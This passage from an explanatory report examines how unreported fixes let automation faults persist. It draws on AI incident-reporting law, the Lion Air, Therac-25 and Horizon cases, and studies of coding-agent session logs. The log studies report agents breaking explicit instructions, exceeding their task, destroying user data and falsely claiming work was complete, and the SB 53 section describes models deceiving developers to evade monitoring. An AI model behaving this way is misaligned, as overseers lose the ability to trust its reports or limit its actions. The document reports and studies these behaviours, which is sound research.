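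The researchers watched two units respond to the results. On one, staff voted for the problem they most wanted to solve. One unit reorganized how it managed a utility room where people kept having to move dirty equipment out of the way. The other drew diagrams of the maneuvers for moving a patient from a bed onto a gurney in a cluttered room, and suggested moving the furniture. The study ended too soon to show whether either change made failures rarer.

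### What the law requires companies to report about AI

Laws on AI incidents cover much more serious events. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

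Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet because amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Provisions the amendments did not change have applied since August 2, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even if the duty to report serious incidents is one of these, it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

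The furniture maker's agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a hiring agent could. Suppose a company uses an agent to shortlist applicants, and the agent keeps rejecting people with foreign degrees. A recruiter notices and puts them back on the list before anyone receives a rejection. However often she does this, it isn't a serious incident, because the malfunction hasn't led to any of the listed harms. If her stand-in lets the rejections go out and they break discrimination law, the agent's provider may have to report the same fault. The 2024 text also requires organizations to tell the provider if they have reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The recruiter's repairs might give her employer such a reason, but only if it knows about them.

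Reports about some agents will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments give the office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive the serious-incident reports for those systems. This rule could cover a model developer's own high-risk agents, but not agents that other firms build on its model.

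California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds, all of which involve harm:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes to or theft of them, resulting in "death or bodily injury"
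- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The statute's fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An employee who catches the deception before it causes harm has still found a reportable incident. This is the clearest case in either law of a caught failure that counts as reportable, though it is very different from a wrong currency or a rejected job applicant.

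Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Other companies will therefore learn little about the causes of particular failures.

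Hospitals' experience suggests that some incidents will go unreported even when rules require reporting them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of their 94 recorded harm events to outside bodies. The hospitals could confirm reporting only five. The other ten included the death of a patient who had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue. Some staff had misunderstood the rules, and others couldn't tell whether anyone had sent a report.

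## Accident investigations: operators who recovered from automation failures

Hospital records show how much information goes missing, but not what anyone would have done with it. Accident investigators can sometimes find out, because they reconstruct who knew about a fault and who had to work without knowing. To blame an unreported repair for an accident, they have to establish that the repair worked well enough to keep the operation going, and that someone who needed to know about the fault didn't. They also need some reason to think this person would have prevented the harm if told, which is the hardest part to establish because it never happened.

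### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, a different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault and landed safely. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety investigators, reconstructs both flights.

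The trouble had started on October 26, when the speed and altitude readings disappeared from the captain's display. By the end of the next day this had happened on three flights, but only two appeared in the maintenance log. After the second flight, an engineer ran a test, erased the fault message and let the aircraft fly on, and nobody logged the fault. The maintenance contractor treated a fault as repetitive once it had occurred three times in 30 days, so logging the second flight would have brought the count to three a day sooner.

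On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the aircraft that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. This fixed the original fault but introduced a worse one, because the new sensor read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it. A proper installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer kept no record of the test values, and the photographs offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

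As the aircraft left Denpasar, the stick shaker began to shake the captain's control column, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. It ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. Then the nose began to drop by itself. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that they were diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain concluded that the stabilizer, the movable tail surface that helps keep the nose level, was moving on its own, and he used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. By then the automatic system had pushed the nose down 12 times in under four minutes. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once. He turned the power off again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand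 for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. KNKT calls the decision to continue the flight "highly unusual".

After landing, the crew returned the switches to their normal position. The captain logged disagreeing speeds, disagreeing altitudes and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. He did not log the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or his use of the switches.

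The captain wasn't hiding anything, though. He spoke to the engineer in Jakarta, filed an electronic safety report that night and messaged the duty manager, who was in Saudi Arabia. The safety report mentioned that an automatic trim system was "running to the wrong direction". FlightGlobal's short account of the investigation leaves out the safety report, which makes him seem less open than he was. By Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard, he did second-order problem solving several times.

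His log entry was incomplete because he misunderstood the failure. He thought the disagreeing speeds, which he had already written down, had caused the stick shaker to activate. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, had pushed the nose down. He had no way of knowing this because the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. An overseer can likewise report an agent's failure in good faith but leave out the most useful detail, because only someone who knows how the agent works would recognize its importance.

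His report was incomplete, and the safety department, which did not process reports overnight, acknowledged it about two hours after the crash. The duty manager read the same text before the crash but thought it described an everyday aircraft problem.

### What a fuller log entry might have changed

Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines used to measure air pressure, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning after it passed tests. KNKT found that the procedures for the logged speed and altitude faults could not have revealed the misaligned sensor. A different procedure would have, but the prompt for it was an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which this aircraft didn't display. Boeing had intended every MAX to have the alert, but because of a software mistake it worked only if the airline had bought an optional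 indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had. The missing alert probably hindered the engineer more than the missing log entries did, although a note that the stabilizer had moved by itself might have persuaded someone to keep the aircraft on the ground.

The next crew also might not have used a fuller entry. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the three problems in the log. The crew from Denpasar had talked to the engineer about the replaced sensor before takeoff, and KNKT thinks this helped the captain identify the problem.

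The next captain met the same failure and kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes by trimming the nose up each time MCAS pushed it down. Meanwhile, the first officer was busy looking for the right checklist and reading it. The captain then handed him the controls without explaining how much correcting he had been doing. The corrections had kept the flight roughly level, so the first officer had little warning of how much the aircraft depended on them. He trimmed too little, and the aircraft hit the water about a minute later. This handover is the closest thing in the KNKT report to an unreported repair in the strict sense. The furniture maker's clerk would do something similar, with far less at stake, if she went on holiday without telling her stand-in about the currency field.

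KNKT lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, not in order of how much each contributed. The eighth is the incomplete log, which KNKT says made it "more difficult" for the engineer and the next crew "to take the appropriate actions".

The design deserves much more of the blame. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but never tested unwanted activation with the larger movement in the simulator. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each unwanted movement. Boeing therefore rated the hazard too low to require the more rigorous analysis that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the reliance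 on one sensor.

In effect, Boeing treated the pilots' repairs as part of the design. The crew from Denpasar showed that pilots could make such a repair, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. A company that deploys an AI agent makes a similar assumption if it accepts a known error rate because a person will check the output.

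A second crash suggests that better information alone may not have been enough to prevent the first. Within ten days of the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had told airlines worldwide about the failure and the procedure for stopping it. This gave pilots far more information than a better log entry would have given the second Lion Air crew. On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after one of its sensors began to give false readings. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarizes, the crew used the cutout switches but then found that manual trim was not working. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack is too high.

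### Therac-25: operators who pressed "proceed"

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from publicly available documents. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place, so the evidence about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software is incomplete.

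The machine often stopped during treatment and displayed a cryptic message, such as "malfunction" followed by a number. If the stop was only a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, for "proceed". Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at one clinic saw about 40 malfunctions on some days. Nearly all the stops were harmless, and operators came to treat them as a nuisance. This is an instance of what Vaughan, writing about NASA, calls the normalization of deviance.

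At a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator noticed that she had typed the wrong treatment mode. She corrected it and switched on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed P to proceed, as she normally did. The first burst had already been a massive overdose, and the second hit the patient as he tried to get up from the table. He died about five months later.

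Whenever the operator in Tyler had pressed P before, the treatment had continued and nobody had seemed to be hurt. This was hardly a repair, because she overrode the machine without first finding out what had gone wrong. An overseer who clicks "approve" whenever an agent stops to ask for permission is much closer to her than to the clerk, who opens the original invoice and checks the currency.

The fault survived mainly because the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had great confidence in its software even after hospitals reported injured patients, rather than because of the operators' habit. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis left out the software, and investigators looked only at the hardware when problems appeared. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54. Three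 weeks later the same operator saw the message again with another patient, who also died. She remembered what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist worked out that the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly. This is good evidence that an operator's knowledge can expose a fault, although no one used hers until after the second fatal overdose.

The strongest example of a hidden fault comes from the Therac-20, an older model than the Therac-25. Its software contained the same error, but it had independent safety circuits that shut the machine down before it could harm anyone. At a center in Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using the machine, then the trouble would disappear for months. Staff got the machine running again each time. A physicist at the center connected the blown fuses with the students'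 unusual way of editing the settings only after the accidents in Tyler.

AECL had meanwhile reused software from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25 and removed the independent circuits. Explaining the fuses earlier might have revealed the error before it hurt a patient. This is speculative, because AECL would have had to hear the explanation in time and believe it, and the company was slow to suspect its software even after patients were injured.

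The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what the designers asked the software to do. MCAS, for example, did what its designers had specified when it received a false sensor reading. Operators may find such failures harder to describe because the software behaves as intended and doesn't produce an error message.

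### Post Office Horizon: corrections that branches could not see

From 1999, the UK Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, built and maintained by the technology company Fujitsu, in more than 11,000 branches. Many of the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run these branches, soon found shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office made them pay under their contracts. About 1,000 people faced prosecution, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) confirms that some were wrongly imprisoned.

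The High Court (2019) rejected the Post Office's argument that Horizon was robust and very unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. A summary the Post Office prepared for its board lists, among the main findings, a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches. The judge also found that Fujitsu had wide powers to edit branch data remotely, under "inadequate" controls.

Fujitsu's support staff used these powers to correct accounts that the software had damaged. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. The supplier's engineers, who were well placed to fix the software, therefore knew about the repair, but the subpostmaster, who would have to pay if the accounts were wrong, did not. At the furniture maker, by contrast, the clerk knows about her corrections and the colleague who maintains the agent does not.

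The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes a bug that closely resembles the clerk's currency error. In 2015, a worker from the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't close, so the worker pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the delivery four times. The branch's accounts then showed a £24,000 shortfall. When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 similar cases at 88 branches over five years. In 108 of them, somebody had corrected the branch's accounts at the time, but the bug had stayed in the system.

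That is one of the clearest examples of repairs allowing a software fault to persist. It is weaker evidence that the repairs caused serious harm, since the great majority of those branches had their accounts corrected.

Unlike the Lion Air captain, who left things out because he didn't understand them, the people discussing another bug understood what the information would do and deliberately limited what others learned. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met about an error that had left the accounts of some 60 branches wrong without alerting the branches. According to a note of the meeting, wider knowledge of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed its data. One option, which the note did not recommend, was for support staff to alter a branch's figures. Doing this without telling the branch, according to the note, could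 raise a moral problem.

Missing information contributed more directly to the harm at the Post Office than in either of the other cases. A pilot who knows about a fault still has to control the aircraft, but a subpostmaster accused of theft needed the information to mount a defense. Prosecutors presented Horizon's figures as reliable, so evidence that the software made errors and that people outside a branch could change its accounts would have given the defense an obvious argument.

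The support staff's repairs were only part of what kept that evidence from defendants. RTÉ reports that the public inquiry found that several senior people at the Post Office knew the first version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". More reports from support staff might not have helped if they had gone to the same managers. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what and when. In July, its chair, Williams (2026), said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion.

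### Successful repairs that nobody investigates

These cases came to light because people died or went to prison, so they can't show how dangerous unreported repairs usually are. If a pilot leaves a symptom out of the log and the engineer finds the fault anyway, no investigator will read the entry.

Boeing's records list 27 flights of 737s with a stick-shaker activation between 2001 and 2018, including the flight from Denpasar. Eighteen turned back, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and for one the outcome is unknown. KNKT studied the Denpasar captain's log entry in detail because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. Boeing's list does not include what the other 26 crews wrote down after their flights.

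Without such a comparison, an incomplete entry before a crash is hard to interpret. Suppose pilots leave something important out of 80 percent of their fault entries. Investigators would then find an incomplete entry before about 80 percent of the crashes that followed a logged fault, even if the omissions made no difference. To show that omissions are dangerous, investigators would need to find incomplete entries more often before crashes than before uneventful flights. None of the log pages KNKT received contained the fault codes that direct engineers to the right procedure, which suggests that incomplete entries were routine. Pages like these must also have preceded many safe flights.

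In hindsight, the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer look like obvious clues to investigators who know that a sensor was misaligned. The duty manager did not know about the misalignment and saw nothing urgent in a report that a trim system was running the wrong way.

The selection can also make unreported repairs look safer than they are. People may be correcting a serious fault that has not yet caused an accident, and accident inquiries would have no record of it. Someone had been resetting the Therac-20 in Chicago for a long time before the deaths in Tyler prompted anyone to ask why.

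Investigating successful recoveries would remove some of this bias, and Indonesian regulations already required it in the Lion Air case. The crew flying from Denpasar had difficulty controlling the aircraft, which made the flight a serious incident that KNKT should have investigated. The duty manager didn't recognize it as one, so the investigation began only after the crash.

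## Session logs: how people correct AI agents at work

Session logs record ordinary work rather than the events leading up to an accident. Software can save every message between a developer and a coding agent, along with every edit the agent makes to a file, and researchers have now collected tens of thousands of these sessions. Unlike the nurses and pilots, these developers oversee AI agents, and they correct them constantly.

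### Corrections that developers put into words

Tang and colleagues took 14,789 of their 20,574 sessions from chat histories that developers published alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the *SWE-chat* collection (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions cover 1,639 repositories, the folders that hold a software project's code and its history.

A language model read each session and listed the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work, quoting the messages that showed this. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each claim and discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates. In many of the discarded cases, the model had flagged agent behavior that the developer hadn't objected to. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 percent of them genuine.

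In 90.50 percent of the episodes, the failure only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.44 percent it did damage that was easy to reverse, and in eleven episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In one of the eleven, an agent changed a login system's settings in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed user data, and then nearly did it again. These figures are approximate, because the model's severity label matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a sample. They also don't measure how much harm agents do overall, because a failure that escapes notice draws no complaint and so isn't among the 16,118 episodes.

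The conversation shows a resolution in only 9.33 percent of episodes, probably because people are quicker to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91.49 percent of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The method makes a high figure likely, because an episode counts only if the developer objected. An error that the agent noticed and fixed first would normally be left out, so the figure is weak evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

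Developers took over and did the work themselves in 5.52 percent of the resolved episodes, about 83 of the 16,118. Tang and colleagues call this a likely underestimate. They could count a takeover only if the developer mentioned it in the chat, and a developer who has just fixed a bug by hand has little reason to tell the agent. Takeovers were most common when the agent had done more than the developer asked, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove.

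The most frequent failure, in 38.33 percent of episodes, was breaking an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, and one turned a minimal database change into a full migration. In 22.58 percent of episodes, the agent misreported its own work. One developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was complete, and it replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. False reports like this are a particular problem because they may lead an overseer to skip a check.

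Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about eight per 1,000 user messages each month. Part of the fall may have occurred because later sessions were more often on the command line, where there were 51 episodes per 1,000 messages, compared with 132 in code editors.

Over the same period, broken constraints and false self-reports grew as a share of all episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly. The shift could also have occurred because developers increasingly fixed small bugs by hand without mentioning them. Complaints about code would then become rarer, and broken constraints would make up more of the remaining complaints, even if the agents failed in the same ways as before.

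### Why failures return in the same project

A session was more likely to contain a failure of this kind if the previous session in the same repository had contained one (probability 0.519) than if it had not (0.336). Tang and colleagues also found that each type of failure tended to be followed by the same type, and they infer that some problems recur until somebody addresses them at their source. If they are right, this supports the claim that repairs let faults persist.

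The same numbers would appear if some projects were harder for agents than others. Suppose half of all sessions are in hard projects, where 62 percent of sessions contain a failure, and half are in easy projects, where 20 percent do. Suppose also that one session has no effect on the next.

| Chance that the next session contains a failure | Hard projects | Easy projects | All projects together |
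|---|---|---|---|
| After a session with a failure | 62% | 20% | 52% |
| After a session without one | 62% | 20% | 34% |

Within each group, the previous session makes no difference. Most sessions with a failure come from hard projects, so the next session is usually in a hard project too. Pooling the two groups therefore reproduces the published gap almost exactly, even though no fault carries over from one session to the next.

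Real projects may well differ this much. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that differences between projects accounted for nearly all the variation in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of how long agents' code lasts in 182 repositories. A common remedy is to compare each project only with itself, as *Will It Survive?* (2026) does to test whether people change agents' code sooner than human code.

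That remedy would only partly help here, because an unfixed fault can make a project look hard. In one episode, an agent joined two commands with "&&", which the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, didn't accept. The agent switched to separate commands after the developer showed it the error. If nobody wrote this down for later sessions, agents on the project would keep producing malformed commands, and the project would look like a hard one. Comparing the project with itself would then hide the fault, since it raises the failure rate in every session. Malformed commands were the type of failure most likely to return, at about four times the rate expected by chance.

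To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know when somebody tried to fix the source and whether the failures then became rarer. Many projects have a file of standing instructions for the agent, and its history shows when people changed it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites one study that found most such files for the code editor Cursor never changed after creation, and another that found the equivalent files for Claude Code tended to accumulate instructions. Neither finding shows whether the changes matched the failures.

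A failure can also return after someone has told the agent about it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and tested whether agents followed them in later tasks. Agents violated 57.5 percent of the applicable preferences when a memory tool stored past corrections and retrieved the relevant ones, compared with 68.4 percent when they had no record of the preferences. The test covered only 29 preferences, and it probably exaggerates how often stored corrections fail because the researchers chose cases in which users had repeated themselves. Still, it shows that a failure's recurrence is poor evidence that nobody told the agent about it.

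The most detailed record of what happens after a correction comes from one person. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures, nearly all from a six-week period, by the agents that maintained his job applications, language notes and other personal records. His policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check after any mistake likely to recur. For 57 of the 118, he corrected the affected document and added neither. Some of those mistakes may have been one-offs, which the policy didn't cover.

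Thirty-nine of the 118 failures came back, and eight others did not come back for at least a week. He couldn't tell about the other 71, mostly because the study ended too soon. Some failures came back despite a process fix. The largest group was out-of-date documents, and each time he added a check for one form of this, another form appeared within nine days. Whether that counts as the same fault returning depends on how broadly one defines the fault. Tang and colleagues used very broad categories, so two unrelated bugs in consecutive sessions both count as "faulty implementation". Their figures are therefore weak evidence that faults persist because nobody fixes the source.

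### What developers keep, change and throw away

Baumann and colleagues studied what happened to the agent's code as well as what users said about it. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commits, the saved versions of a project. The September 2026 version of the dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. It covers only people who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository.

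Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, pushed back or interrupted in 50.2 percent of turns. Tang and colleagues found only about one episode for every 20 messages in command-line sessions, partly because they counted more strictly. One of their episodes can contain several complaints. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction even if the user is only supplying information missing from the original request, so the agents did not necessarily fail in half of turns.

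Still, these users speak up about failures far more often than the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed, who drew attention to 7 percent of problems. One likely reason is that a developer who tells the agent about a failure gets it repaired, whereas a nurse had to fetch the linen herself and then make a phone call to report the problem. But unless the correction outlasts the session or reaches somebody who can change the agent, correcting it is still first-order problem solving.

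Baumann and colleagues traced the code by replaying every change the agent made to a file, marking each line it wrote, and comparing the result with what the developer committed. They could do this reliably for just under half of the sessions. The table leaves out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code themselves.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All sessions | Agent and human both wrote code | Agent wrote at least 99% |
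|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Human overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Human deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The figures for human overwrites are approximate because they are 100 minus the sum of the other three rows. Survival was 44.3 percent in the April version of the collection. The increase may reflect better agents, but the collection also more than tripled in size and grew to include a much wider range of projects and tools.

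An overwrite is the closest match in the table to the furniture maker's clerk correcting a currency field. The table counts lines rather than failures, so direct repair may not be as rare next to deletion as the 2.7 percent suggests. A developer can fix a serious bug by changing one line, and then delete 300 lines because the agent wrote a feature nobody wanted. If a typical repair changes three lines, overwriting 27 lines in every 1,000 would mean nine repairs.

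Some of the deletions may also be repairs. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found that the commit contained similar code in eight cases. In the other 92, the code did not reappear in any form. If eight percent of all deleted lines were reworked, the share that people changed by hand would rise from 2.7 to about 5 percent. The remaining deletions could be rejected features, temporary files or faulty code that a developer removed without replacing it.

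The table also doesn't show which of these changes were silent. A developer may overwrite a line after arguing with the agent about it, or without mentioning it to the agent at all. The collection contains both the messages and the code, so researchers could match them, but the published analysis reports pushback and what happened to the code separately.

The third column covers vibe coding, in which the agent writes practically all the code. Its share of sessions rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. Developers kept more of the agent's code in these sessions, which could mean that the code was better or that they reviewed it less carefully. An automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines committed in these sessions, compared with 0.15 in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. The higher rate makes less careful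 review a more plausible explanation, although the projects may also have differed.

If this trend continues, silent repair by editing could become less common among developers, because people who leave all the writing to the agent also have to ask it for corrections. More of the problems they notice would then appear in the log, but any they miss would go into the product.

### Failures that users never mention

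Most people who talk to an AI system aren't developers, and their conversations contain far fewer complaints than developers' do. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analyzed 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. A language model flagged failures in 62,557 of them. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12 percent the user did, and the other 9 percent were mixed.

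The 79 percent includes both unnoticed errors and unreported repairs. Suppose ChatGPT writes a cover letter with the wrong job title. One user doesn't notice and sends the letter. Another corrects the title in a word processor before sending it. Both conversations end after one reply, and both count as invisible failures. In the most common pattern Potts and Sudhof identified, "the walkaway", the conversation stops without explanation, which could happen in either case.

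A third possibility is that nothing went wrong from the user's point of view. A model judged whether conversations had failed, using a list of signals such as an unstated assumption or an answer longer than the user needed. A second model agreed in 94 percent of a sample, but both could make the same mistake about what the user wanted.

In 63 percent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain about the reply. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. That share is probably a better guide to how often people stay silent while they are still using the system, though it still averages over old models and every kind of topic.

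Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The share of failed answers fell from 41.7 percent to less than 10 percent, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the invisibility of the remaining ones is weak evidence of how users behave, because no user saw the new answers or could have objected to them.

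Among the ten most common topics, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. When a program crashes, the user knows something is wrong and often needs the chatbot's help to repair it. In the clerk's case, by contrast, the wrong currency doesn't stop anything from working, and she can correct it without help. Logs of office work with agents may therefore contain fewer corrections than logs of coding, even if the agents fail as often.

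### The repairs that logs miss

When a developer opens the file and changes the code, the conversation doesn't record the correction. Tang and colleagues point out that some failures are more likely to go unrecorded than others. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores instructions or exceeds its task. Minor code errors are the most likely to go unrecorded, because a developer can fix them in the editor in less time than it takes to describe them.

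*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) supports this explanation with observations of people who shared a design workspace with an agent. Participants either guided the agent in speech or writing or edited the work themselves, whichever was easier. Several preferred to adjust fine details such as spacing by hand. Tucker's experiment showed the same pattern, in that the nurses with the shortest walk to get missing supplies spoke up about them the least.

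So the missing repairs are a biased sample. They are mostly small and quick, and some will have been made many times. A company that used chat logs to decide what to improve would learn a lot about agents that exceed their instructions and much less about problems like the clerk's currency field.

Other logs do include the steps people take themselves. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete tasks on websites with an agent, and recorded whether the person or the agent took each step. On ten set tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps. Some stepped in briefly and handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, often without giving the agent another turn. A log that contains only messages could miss the second group's repairs.

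Agent error was only one of the reasons people gave for stepping in. Some had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realized it only when the agent chose a different one. Others took over before anything went wrong because an earlier attempt had failed. Counting every human step as a repair would therefore overstate the number of failures, even with a perfect record of who did what.

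In some arrangements, people hardly make repairs by hand. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, recorded every message in three experiments that one scientist ran with a team of agents. For each correction, they traced who introduced, caught and fixed the error. The scientist caught many errors but is recorded as fixing only one. Once, the scientist saw from a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimeters apart, although the setting allowed steps of 0.01. The scientist got this fixed by reporting it, and an agent corrected the program so that the remaining measurements could use the finer step.

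This record covers only one scientist at one laboratory, and it may have gaps. It includes the changes that agents made to files, but the scientist could also open the generated programs in a separate editor. A correction made there might have left no message in the record.

### Measuring silent repairs from edit histories

Researchers can observe edits that nobody mentions. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined 53,600 edits to AI-suggested code that developers had accepted. Most came within 15 minutes of acceptance, and 56 percent changed what the code did. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used records from code editors and found that deletions rose by about 102 a month among people who used AI, compared with about 8 among those who didn't, even though the developers reported little change in how much they edited. Neither study identifies which edits repaired a failure, and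 the first covers suggested snippets rather than agents' work.

A study of unreported repair could combine such records with the chat. The software would save a copy of each file when the agent finished a turn and another when the developer committed the code. Any difference between the two copies that the agent's tools hadn't produced would be a human edit. The researchers would then have to decide which edits were repairs, look for any reports of the failures they fixed, and check whether those failures happened again.

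Deciding what counts as a repair is the hardest part. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined why developers changed agents' code before accepting it. The most established contributors to a project mainly reorganized the code and improved its documentation, while occasional contributors more often fixed bugs. Commit messages give some indication of the reason for a change. When Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, and simple keyword rules did much worse. A stricter method would be to run the program before and after the edit and count a repair only if something that had failed now worked, but this would miss faults that no test covers.

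Analysts looking for reports should check commit messages, bug reports and the agent's standing instructions as well as the chat. Suppose developers correct 100 failures, 60 by telling the agent and 40 by editing the code. Six of the 60 corrections lead to a lasting instruction, and ten of the 40 edits lead to a bug report that reaches someone who can change the agent. An analyst who read only the chat would count 60 failures and miss 40. With all the records, the analyst would find that 16 of the 100 repairs had led to an instruction or a bug report that could prevent a repeat. The reporting rate r in the earlier arithmetic about what managers see would then be 0.16.

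Researchers could use the same data to test whether faults persist when nobody reports them. They would track each fault within its own project and compare how often it recurred before and after someone changed the instructions. They would then compare these faults with ones that people had only repaired over the same weeks. Otherwise, if a new version of the agent removed both kinds of fault, researchers could wrongly credit the instruction. People also tend to write an instruction after a bad week, and the following week would probably have been better anyway.

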